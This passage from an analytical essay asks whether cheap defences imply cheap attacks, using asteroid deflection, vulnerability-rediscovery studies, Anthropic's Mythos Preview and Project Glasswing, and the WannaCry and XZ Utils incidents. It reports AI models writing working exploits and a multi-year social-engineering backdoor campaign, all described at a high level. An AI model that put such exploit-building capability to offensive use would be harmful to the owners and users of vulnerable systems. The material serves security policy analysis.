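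This is better evidence about the difference between deflecting an asteroid and steering one towards Earth than a diagram of targets. A push much stronger than planned usually helps a defender but makes an attacker miss. The figure of 27 exaggerates the error because 73 seconds was the minimum for success, not a forecast, though the result was still larger than the models had predicted. Andrews notes that a defender could also hit too hard and break a loosely bound asteroid into several pieces that are still heading for Earth.

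Part of this asymmetry comes from ignorance about how asteroids respond to impacts, which scientists are working to reduce. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has now reached the two asteroids, and its first close images, released in November 2026, show how much the models had to predict correctly. Scientists had debated whether the impact had left a crater, changed Dimorphos's shape or done neither. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos itself. Dimorphos used to keep the same face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically, and hundreds of loose boulders surround the pair. In *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026), Hera's manager, Ian Carnelli, says the two missions together are a step towards making deflection "a reliable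 tool". A reliable tool has predictable effects, which an attacker would need more than a defender does. Earth will still be a small target, but it will be less protected by uncertainty as researchers learn how asteroids respond.

### Harm by mistake

The reply about cheaper weapons does not address accidents. Sagan and Ostro mentioned "inadvertence" as well as intention, and later writers have developed the point. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, consider spacecraft that visit an asteroid for science or publicity. Near a planet there can be small regions, called keyholes, where gravity would bend an asteroid's path towards a later collision. If a spacecraft accidentally struck an asteroid that was due to pass near keyholes, it might push it into one and create an emergency years later. They discuss an asteroid that will pass close to Earth in 2029, but stress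 that it currently poses no threat.

Boley and Byers worry particularly about private missions, which could involve relatively small actors. In 2019 SpaceIL became the first non-state body to put a spacecraft on the Moon, although it crashed. An organisation like that could cause an accident without any hostile motive or skill at aiming. The group through which 18 space agencies coordinate planetary defence cannot forbid a mission, even by its own members, so they want national regulators to consult it before licensing private launches to asteroids.

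A real deflection could go wrong in the same way. In a conference paper described by Smithsonian Magazine, researchers warn that a badly placed push could send an asteroid through a keyhole and make a second mission necessary, perhaps at short notice. A push that is too weak may only move the point of impact from one country to another. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) uses the name "Real Deflection Dilemma" for the fact that a mission necessarily endangers people and property not previously under threat.

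An accident of this kind would still require a coincidence, because most collisions with most asteroids would have no effect on Earth. Planners can also choose targets that never come near enough to matter, as NASA did with DART. The danger justifies checking missions in advance, but it is a weak reason to leave deflection untested, since people who had never practised would be more likely to make these mistakes in a real emergency.

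### Finding asteroids and moving them

Finding asteroids is far cheaper than moving them, which removes much of the apparent symmetry. Sagan and Ostro estimated that there were about 2,000 Earth-crossing asteroids a kilometre or more across, so the Spaceguard plan would have cost roughly $150,000 per asteroid. Without adjusting for inflation, DART cost more than 2,000 times that to nudge a single, much smaller asteroid.

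The survey is also the part that most improves safety in the near term. If it finds 95 per cent of the large asteroids and none of them is on course for Earth, the estimated chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact in the next century falls from about one in 5,000 to about one in 100,000, excluding comets. The estimate falls because the survey has shown that those asteroids don't need to be deflected. This also reduces r in the inequality above, which further weakens the case for building early. The remaining work is to find smaller objects. Davis (2024) reports that NASA planned to launch a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2028 to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across.

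A catalogue of asteroids does carry some risk. Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of the large asteroids known in 1994 would pass close enough in a century for someone to steer it into Earth, but that an attacker with a nearly complete list might find a candidate within a few years. They also feared that news of thousands of near misses would frighten the public into demanding defences against threats that did not exist. But a list of orbits doesn't give anyone the means to move an asteroid, and it lets every observatory notice when one leaves its predicted path. As with air filters, the survey's low price is almost no evidence about how cheap the harm would be.

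DART is evidence that a state could one day steer an asteroid, but it is much weaker evidence that a small team could. Its budget was over 3,000 times the cost of the search that broke HAWK, and NASA also drew on decades of experience not counted in that budget. Even if steering an asteroid towards Earth cost the same as DART, a small team could not pay for it.

Such a team might try to take over a mission that someone else had paid for. Founders Pledge considers an attack on the computers that control a deflection test, and finds that aiming would still be a problem, because a system built only to push an asteroid off its path may be unable to steer one into a planet. Sabotage would be easier if an asteroid were already on course for Earth, because a group could disable the one mission sent to stop it without having to aim anything.

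## Software flaws: do attackers find what defenders find?

As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried to steer an asteroid into Earth, so there are no attempts to count. But attackers look for software flaws every day, and large projects record the flaws people report. Some of these records name everyone who reported the same flaw, so researchers can measure how often people find a flaw that someone else has already found.

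Security researchers call a flaw that weakens a system's security a vulnerability, and a working way to use it an exploit. Repairing a vulnerability is a hole-closing measure, so how much danger its discovery implies depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaw, or one just as useful, and could have turned it into an exploit.

### Rescorla's question and Ozment's reply

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) agreed with most people that it is better for a defender to find a vulnerability than an attacker, but doubted that this was enough to justify searching for them. A repair only protects people from attackers who would have found the vulnerability anyway. If nobody else would have found it, announcing the repair reveals it to attackers, and many machines stay unrepaired for months.

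His model has two costs. C_pub is the damage attackers do after a vulnerability becomes public, and C_priv is the damage they do while only a few of them know about it. A defender who reports the vulnerability brings about C_pub. A defender who keeps quiet causes no damage unless an attacker rediscovers it, which has probability p. In that case there are secret attacks first, and public ones once somebody notices. Reporting therefore lowers the expected damage only if

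p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

or, rearranged, if C_priv / C_pub > (1 − p) / p. When p is 50 per cent, the secret attacks must do more damage than the public ones. When p is 10 per cent, they must do more than nine times as much. Rescorla expected them to do less, because fewer attackers take part and heavy use of a secret vulnerability soon gives it away.

To estimate p, he assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order, and checked whether finding them gets harder as a program ages, as it should if the supply is running out. He found only weak signs of this. On the most favourable reading, it took about two and a half years to find half the vulnerabilities, but the data were also consistent with a supply that never shrinks, which would put p close to zero. He also argued that even if attackers eventually find everything, later damage is better than damage now. At a discount rate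 of 3 per cent a year, the postponed damage counts for 89 per cent as much, so attacks that begin in secret would have to be about 12 per cent worse overall before reporting was worthwhile. He recommended moving some effort from finding vulnerabilities to installing repairs faster, though he made an exception for research into new kinds of flaw.

If Rescorla was right, a defender finding a flaw easily is almost no evidence that an attacker will find it too. In response, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) counted 182 vulnerabilities that Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited to outside reporters. For 14 of them, or 7.7 per cent, at least two people had found the flaw independently before Microsoft repaired it. Ozment thought this was probably an undercount, because most repairs took less than three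 months and nobody reports a flaw that is already public.

He also explained why people don't discover flaws in random order. They use similar tools and concentrate on the small parts of a program that matter most for security. When somebody describes a new type of flaw, many others look for more examples. In 2004, for instance, people published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics software within about three months.

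Ozment's count shows that p, the chance of rediscovery, is not negligible, but it doesn't settle whether reporting is worthwhile. If p were 7.7 per cent, secret attacks would still have to do more than twelve times the damage of public ones for reporting to be worthwhile. But Ozment measured rediscovery over a few months, whereas Rescorla's p covers the rest of the software's life and is therefore higher. How much higher depends on how the rediscovery rate changes over the years, which the bulletins could not show.

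### Two studies with different answers

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure the rate more directly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart at the research organisation RAND, used a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used the public and internal records of four open-source projects.

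| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 vulnerabilities that a private research group collected over 14 years | 2,679 vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, that people reported over nine years |
| What counts as rediscovery | The vulnerability becomes public | A second party reports it, usually before the repair comes out |
| Result | About 5.8 per cent in a year, and under 1 per cent in 90 days | 12.7 per cent overall, from 3.5 per cent for the encryption library OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android |

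The Harvard figures correct an earlier estimate. In July 2017, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported a rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 per cent within a year, based on more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, and people still quote those numbers. A week later, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explained that many apparent duplicates in the records for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and Schneier checked the Chrome records by hand and published the lower figures in October. They also withdrew a suggestion that rediscovery of flaws held by the US National Security Agency (NSA) might explain up to a third of the zero-day vulnerabilities detected in use each year.

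Even after the correction, the Harvard rate is about twice RAND's, mainly because the two studies sampled different things. RAND's collection resembled what a sophisticated state might keep for its own operations. A state has reason to keep vulnerabilities that are hard to find and known to work, which other people are least likely to come across. Harvard sampled flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, and an attacker could not necessarily have used all of them. Data that the company Bugcrowd gave the Harvard researchers are consistent with this explanation. In those data, people rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent of those in the next tier down.

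The studies also differed in whose rediscoveries they counted. RAND compared a private collection with public knowledge, so it would have missed a vulnerability that a foreign intelligence agency had found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy worry most about this kind of rediscovery. In her slides on the study, Ablon wrote that comparing several private collections would have been ideal. The Harvard researchers counted second reports from anyone, including the software maker's own staff, but mostly had to stop counting once a fix came out. Their records also have gaps. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

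For the symmetry claim, the lower rate fits vulnerabilities that skilled attackers prize, and the higher rate fits those found by ordinary searching. Neither rate measures rediscovery by attackers, whom no study has been able to observe directly. At either rate, the share of vulnerabilities rediscovered also grows over time. RAND found that the vulnerabilities it studied stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average. If 5.8 per cent of them became public each year, about 45 per cent would be public within ten years.

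Rediscovery does not seem to happen at a steady rate, though. In Chrome, about two-thirds of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month. This may be partly because researchers notice where others are finding flaws and look there too, in which case the finds are not fully independent. A defender who has just found a flaw in a part of a program that many researchers are searching can therefore expect others to find it sooner than the yearly average implies.

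### Why a low rate is not reassuring

A low rediscovery rate, meaning that attackers rarely find what defenders find, can be a bad sign because it can mean that there are a great many vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, all equally easy to find. Defenders find and repair 100, and an attacker searching separately finds ten. On average, only one of the attacker's ten has been repaired, and the other nine still work. If the program had only 120 vulnerabilities, repairing 100 would remove more than eight of the attacker's ten on average.

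When a defender finds a flaw in the program with 1,000 vulnerabilities, that is weak evidence that an attacker will find the same flaw, but good evidence that an attacker can find another just as easily. Most attackers don't mind which flaw they use. The symmetry claim can therefore hold for a program as a whole while failing for nearly every individual flaw, and repairs help least when a program has the most flaws.

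Ozment had some evidence that the supply of vulnerabilities runs down. Two statistical models that fit the history of vulnerability discoveries in an early version of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, estimated that only a few remained, about four in one model and eleven in the other. A later analysis with more data found a slower decline. Such models extrapolate from flaws found with existing methods, so their estimates can leave out flaws that only a better method would find.

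### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

The 2026 search that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD used such a method, the model Claude Mythos Preview. The search cost $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. Carlini and colleagues also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, and found, among other things, a 16-year-old vulnerability in code that automated tests had run millions of times. A small actor could afford either search.

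Neither of those two flaws was a cheap route to catastrophe. The OpenBSD flaw would have let an attacker crash machines remotely, which is serious for whoever depends on them but doesn't give the attacker control. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate tasks, and until early 2026 AI models were much better at finding them. In March, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, their best model at the time, was far better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

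This advantage for defenders disappeared with the next model. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' JavaScript code. It turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29 attempts. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

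Anyone with access to such a model no longer needs much skill to turn a flaw into an attack. The researchers had not trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which every AI company is pursuing. They write that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is shared search, in which attackers and defenders use the same tools, and it makes the symmetry claim stronger for software than it was when Rescorla wrote.

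Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to gain more in the end. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed random data into other software until something crashes. When fuzzers came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The precedent is encouraging about the long run, because a company can search its code before releasing it and an attacker can't. It is less encouraging about software already in use, and the researchers warn that the transition may be "tumultuous".

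### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic responded by giving defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on 7 April and let eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use Mythos Preview to search their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software could do the same. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* records that the project was later extended to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October, Anthropic announced that members would move into a programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals have to qualify.

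A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they repair flaws during it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May reports that partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were that severe. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes figures of 1,596 reported and 97 repaired across all levels of severity.

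The most recent detailed count, from nearly five months after the launch, shows the same bottleneck. It comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) by Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck and has followed the project from the start. At that point Anthropic had 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in its public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as repaired, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. On either figure, fewer than 2 per cent of the findings had led to a confirmed repair.

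That percentage makes the backlog look somewhat worse than it is, because nobody has checked most of the findings and some will turn out to be wrong or trivial. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries from the ledger. Where both ratings were available, the model had rated 91.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, who received five findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed one as a vulnerability. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the Harvard study, complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing has been patched and that the company withholds the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, restricting the model gave defenders less time than Anthropic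 hoped.

Organisations that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 in three weeks. The delay is worst for open-source software, where somebody has to confirm each finding, write it up and send it to a maintainer, who is often a volunteer. Serious vulnerabilities took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

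The low price of these searches therefore covers only part of the cost of protection. A defender also has to pay to check and repair every serious flaw and distribute the fix, while an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works and doesn't need anyone's agreement. Finding flaws has become cheap for both sides, but the rest of the defender's work has not become cheaper at the same rate. A list of unrepaired flaws is also a risk, since anyone who stole it would get the results of the search for free.

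### Different searchers, same flaws

In spring 2026, open-source developers began to report that different people using language models were finding the same vulnerabilities at nearly the same time. They were discussing coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, then waits for a fix or a deadline before telling the public. This relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime.

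One participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question, so vulnerabilities found this way "should be considered already publicly known". Another, Clemens Lang, replied that his team was receiving duplicate reports during the secret period from groups that use language models. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, added that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, were getting duplicates in the few days they take to fix a flaw. Three weeks later, Bagnall (2026) wrote in the same discussion that perhaps a third of the valid security reports to Samba, a file-sharing program, were arriving more than once. He thought the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way, so a duplicate may suggest that a finding is real.

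These are impressions from busy developers, not measurements, and they are not directly comparable with the Harvard rate, which covered mostly severe vulnerabilities. Part of the increase could also come from more people searching, whatever tools they use. Still, a third is a large share for only a few days. If p rises from 7.7 per cent to a third in Rescorla's formula, reporting becomes worthwhile when secret attacks do twice as much damage as public ones, instead of twelve times as much.

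Bachmeyer's proposal is probably right about flaws that a widely available model finds when asked a simple question, but it is too strong as a general rule. Even at Samba, about two-thirds of the valid reports had no duplicate. Not everyone can yet find a flaw that only a restricted model can detect, though public models keep catching up. How much secrecy is still worthwhile depends on who else has a model that can find the flaw.

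Project Glasswing offers a rough check on the older studies. Garrity found 18 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had already repaired before Anthropic told them. If all 18 were among the 202 that the ledger listed as repaired, they would make up about 9 per cent of that group, which is in the range of the older studies. Some of those repairs may have been side effects of other changes, but Garrity expects more such cases the longer Anthropic holds on to its findings.

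### How a repair points to the flaw

Reporting a vulnerability quickly can help attackers find it, a drawback that Rescorla included in C_pub. Once the program is repaired, anyone who has both versions can compare them, and the differences show where the problem was and often what kind it was. An attacker can then concentrate on a few lines of code instead of searching millions. In open-source software the change is public as soon as the developers make it, even if they don't mention security.

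Rescorla thought makers of closed software, who don't publish their code, might avoid this by slipping repairs into routine updates. But he mentioned persistent rumours that attackers were taking such updates apart to see what had changed. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can work on closed software too, and can turn vulnerabilities that are publicly known but not yet widely repaired into exploits. In the Firefox test, for example, Mozilla had repaired all of the vulnerabilities in the next version of the browser, so the exploits would have threatened only people who had not updated.

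Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a vulnerability around 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give people time to install it. The delay withholds the explanation, but attackers can still see which code the patch changed, so they no longer need to be good at finding flaws. A patch is therefore most likely to help attackers between its release and its installation.

Bagnall draws a different conclusion from Bachmeyer. If models make it easy to turn a repair into an attack, he argues, developers of related systems have more reason to release their repairs simultaneously, even if keeping the flaw secret beforehand achieves little. He adds that the answer may depend on how people install software. His colleagues' workstations update some programs automatically, while upgrading their cloud servers seems to be a full-time job for several engineers. If a program updates itself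 everywhere within a day, C_pub is small and reporting is nearly always right. When organisations rarely update their machines, releasing the same repair can leave many people exposed for months.

In Rescorla's calculation, shared search therefore raises both p, which favours reporting, and C_pub, which counts against it. Installing repairs faster lowers C_pub without affecting p, so his advice to put more effort into installation has become more valuable, even though his estimate of p now looks much too low.

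### Are attackers using what AI finds?

If flaws that defenders find easily were also easy for attackers to find and use, there should be signs of it in the attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) identified 1,061 published vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, and checked them against VulnCheck's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Fourteen of them, or 1.3 per cent, were on the list. Across all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, the number newly known to be exploited was 1.4 per cent of the number newly published. Of the 126 published vulnerabilities that Garrity traced to Anthropic's findings, attackers had used one.

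Over the same half-year, published vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent from the previous six months, but the number newly known to have been exploited rose by only 10 per cent, to 495. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity concludes that the danger is real but has so far been exaggerated. His figures are at least evidence against the idea that attackers immediately exploit whatever AI helps defenders find.

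They are weaker evidence about the longer run. Fourteen is a small number, consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Evidence of an attack also takes time to appear. Vulnerabilities added to the list in early 2026 had been public for a median of 80 days, so many of the recent AI finds had not been public long enough to show up.

The 1.3 and 1.4 per cent figures are also less comparable than they look. The 1.4 per cent includes attacks on vulnerabilities published in earlier years, which attackers have had much longer to exploit. The 1.3 per cent covers only AI-assisted finds, and if most of those are recent, attackers may be using them somewhat more often than other vulnerabilities of the same age. Garrity doesn't break the AI finds down by age, so we can't tell from his figures.

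Some attacks are also never discovered. A criminal who takes over thousands of websites is hard to miss, but an intelligence agency that reads one ministry's email may go unnoticed for years. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and these machines detected attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities. For the rest, VulnCheck relied on reports from others.

A bigger limitation is that all 1,061 vulnerabilities were public, so the count excludes flaws that attackers found with a model and kept secret. The count can therefore show whether attackers use what defenders have found with AI, but not how much attackers are finding with AI themselves.

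Garrity also gives a figure closer to that question, the share of known exploited vulnerabilities that attackers were already using on or before the day of publication. In these cases, attackers probably knew about the vulnerability before most defenders did, so the share should rise if models are helping attackers find vulnerabilities before defenders do. It fell from 28.9 per cent in 2025 to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. But that half-year ended only twelve weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and few people outside Anthropic's partners could have used a model like it by then.

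## WannaCry and XZ Utils: attacks stopped by one person

Two attacks on computer systems are famous largely because one person did so much to stop each of them. In May 2017 the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins crippled the malicious program WannaCry by registering a web domain for about ten dollars. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, investigated a half-second delay and discovered a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the widely used software XZ Utils. If a cheap protection is evidence that causing harm is about as cheap, these attacks should have been cheap too.

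### The ten-dollar domain

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, so it could spread between computers without anyone opening a file. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effect on England's National Health Service (NHS). It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that provide hospital and other care, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The UK government's *Securing cyber resilience* puts the cost to the NHS at roughly £92 million, with £19 million from lost care and the rest from computer support and repair.

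Hutchins published his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the next day under the name MalwareTech. He came back from lunch at about 2.30 p.m., obtained a copy of the worm and saw it trying to contact a domain that nobody owned. He registered the domain, for $10.69 according to The Week's *The worldwide cyberattack has been halted by a 22-year-old researcher*. Researchers routinely register such domains to count infected machines. He didn't know that WannaCry shut itself down whenever the domain responded. His team worked that out only in the evening, after a few minutes of panic when they thought the registration had triggered the encryption.

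The $10.69 is misleading in the same way as the $50 for the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, because it covers only the attempt that succeeded. Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, which would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at that price, and this one happened to stop a worm.

Keeping the domain online was also hard work. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that the operators of a large network of hijacked devices had flooded the domain with traffic, and that police had seized two of the team's servers in France, mistakenly believing that the domain was spreading WannaCry. Hutchins's colleague Jamie Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days. On 16 May the internet company Cloudflare took over protecting the domain for free. Many machines remained infected, and in June 2019 alone the domain prevented about 60 million attempts to encrypt files.

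Estimates of how many computers the domain saved in the first weeks vary widely. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) counted 416,989 connections by 19 May, almost all from infections that the domain had stopped. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), from the company that employed Hutchins, estimated that the domain had averted 16 million ransoms after two weeks. Kryptos Logic's figure is a projection, but MalwareTech's count may be too low because many computers can share one internet connection.

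### What the attacks cost

WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had secretly developed for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Three former NSA operators told the New York Times, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The agency then used it for more than five years. Someone stole it and published it a few weeks before WannaCry appeared, so WannaCry's makers didn't have to develop the most difficult component themselves.

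WannaCry's creators were probably not a small actor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that a team working for the North Korean government created the worm, after two earlier versions. But the leak had made the exploit available to small actors too. In 2018 an attack using EternalBlue cost Allentown, Pennsylvania, about $1 million to fix, and the city's chief information officer described the program responsible as "commodity malware", sold to criminals with no particular target in mind. The leak was therefore the evidence that a cheap route to harm had opened in 2017, and the price of Hutchins's domain added nothing to it.

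The XZ attack took much more work. XZ Utils compresses data, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. On several of them, the program that administrators use to control computers remotely loaded part of XZ. The backdoor would have let the attackers run any command on those computers without logging in.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, dates the first visible step of the operation to 29 October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless contribution. Many useful ones followed. In spring 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the software directly. The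 first version with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first contribution.

Freund thought the attack was too complex for one person working for a few weeks, and The Intercept (2024) called it "a sophisticated, meticulous operation". Its cost isn't public. If three people had worked on it full time for 28 months at $150,000 a year each, it would have cost about $1 million. That may be too high, since the visible work would hardly have kept three people busy. A modest organisation could afford that much, but fewer could find skilled people who would keep up a deception for over two years without knowing whether it would work.

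Freund's discovery took a tiny fraction of that effort. Freund (2024) reported in his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ, compared with 0.3 before. He had been working on something else, and wrote that he was not a security researcher. He alerted Linux developers privately on 28 March 2024 and the public on 29 March. The same day, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised people to go back to an earlier version in its alert *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024). The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux. The security executive Alex Stamos, quoted by Windows Central, said it might have surpassed every earlier backdoor in reach and effectiveness if it had spread further.

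### Why stopping them was cheap

Both attacks took little effort to stop because the attackers had made a mistake. Every copy of WannaCry checked the same unregistered domain. Hutchins thinks this was a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied. Researchers often run malicious programs in a sealed test system that answers every web request, so an answer from an unregistered domain would reveal the test. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, is not convinced by this explanation or by the theory that the attackers wanted an off switch, because there are better ways to do either and attackers know that researchers quickly register such domains.

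Hutchins warned at once that the attackers could remove the check and try again. Within days another version appeared with a different domain. The researcher msuiche (2017) registered that domain and stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the worm. This worked only because whoever altered the worm had left the check in. The same method was no help against NotPetya, a later Russian attack that used the same exploit and cost the drug company Merck $670 million. Hankins told TechCrunch "We're not getting a kill switch this time" when another flaw that a worm could exploit came to light in 2019.

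The XZ attackers' mistake was releasing code that ran slowly and caused errors. They released a second version to hide the errors, but logins were still slow enough for Freund to notice. They may have been in a hurry. At the end of February, a Linux developer doing routine cleanup had proposed a change that would apparently have defeated the backdoor. According to the timeline, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attackers knew the change was coming and sped up their plans. Other developers accepted the change on 5 March, more than three weeks before Freund's warning. The attack might therefore have failed even without him, at least on systems that adopted the change before the new version of XZ.

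These mistakes are weak evidence of what the attacks cost. Careless attackers may make more of them and may also tend to have low budgets, which would put the likelihood ratio slightly above 1. But the XZ attackers were patient and careful for more than two years, and one engineer still caught them by accident.

### Which rescues become famous

Rescues that took little effort make good stories, so the famous ones are a poor sample of how people stop attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 serious attempted attacks. Routine work stops 900, lucky finds stop ten, and 90 succeed. If journalists report half of the lucky rescues but only one in a hundred of the routine ones, the public hears about five lucky rescues and nine routine ones. Luck then accounts for about 36 per cent of the rescues people know about, but only about 1 per cent of all rescues.

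Routine software updates also protected against WannaCry. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, and on 17 March and again on 28 April the NHS's technology body told trusts to install it. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had computers that lacked the patch or were too old to receive it, so a trust that had installed it on all its computers in April had no outbreak for newspapers to report in May.

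The stories also give one person too much credit. Grooten points out that registering unclaimed domains was so common that somebody was bound to register this one, and Hutchins was the first. His speed still mattered, because the worm was infecting thousands of computers every minute, according to TechCrunch. At 2,000 a minute, an hour's delay would have meant 120,000 more infections. In the XZ case, another developer, Florian Weimer, first isolated the hidden code, and Freund thanked many others who had helped.

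Attacks that nobody notices are missing from the record. Cox describes the XZ backdoor as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, but others may have gone undetected. If people detect half of such backdoors, one detection suggests that there have been about two, and if they detect a tenth, about ten. In NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024), the interviewer quotes Freund's remark that "we got unreasonably lucky", which suggests a low detection rate. However, several developers had already run into crashes or errors in the new version, so someone else might have found the backdoor later. The possibility of other, undiscovered backdoors is a better reason for worry than the symmetry claim. It comes from the luck involved in the find, so it would be just as worrying if Freund had come across the backdoor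 by chance during a million-dollar project.

### Leverage from shared components

The XZ case does support the narrower conclusion that a component shared by many systems and maintained by very few people gives great leverage to anyone who can change it. An attacker who breaks into computers one at a time pays for each of them, while the XZ attackers could have reached many by winning the trust of one tired volunteer. If their operation cost $1 million and the backdoor had reached a million servers, they would have paid a dollar per server.

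A defender gets the same leverage. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, withdrew the bad release on the day Freund reported it, and everyone who then updated from Debian got the safe one. But the symmetry is only in how far a change spreads once somebody can make it. The attackers took more than two years to get into that position, whereas Freund only had to convince people who already controlled the software.

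WannaCry's leverage came from a different source. Microsoft has thousands of engineers to maintain Windows, but every computer that lacked the repair had the same flaw. The worm's design gave Hutchins leverage over the attackers, because every copy depended on one domain. Once he owned it, the hospitals depended on it too, because anyone who knocked it offline could have restarted the attack. For four days, the hospitals' safety depended largely on two exhausted men in their early twenties who were working from home.

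Freund told NPR that, as far as he knew, Collin had maintained XZ alone and unpaid for nearly 20 years. He wants companies to pay the people who maintain such software, as some began to do for OpenSSL after the Heartbleed flaw. Paying for a second trusted maintainer would work much like a general barrier, because it would help without anyone having to predict the form of the next attack. It would make a lone volunteer less vulnerable to pressure and add a second person to check each change.

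By 2026 there was some new money for open-source security, but also a great deal of new work for maintainers, who faced a backlog of flaws that AI had found. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups, which accompanied Project Glasswing, would come to less than $4,000 for each of the more than 1,000 projects whose code the company searched. Overworked maintainers have good reason to welcome a competent stranger who offers to help, which is how Jia Tan gained control of XZ. Language models that write useful code could also make it less work to keep up a false identity like Jia Tan's for two years. Maintainers can use the same models to check a newcomer's contributions, but they still have to decide whom to trust with publishing the next version.

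## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

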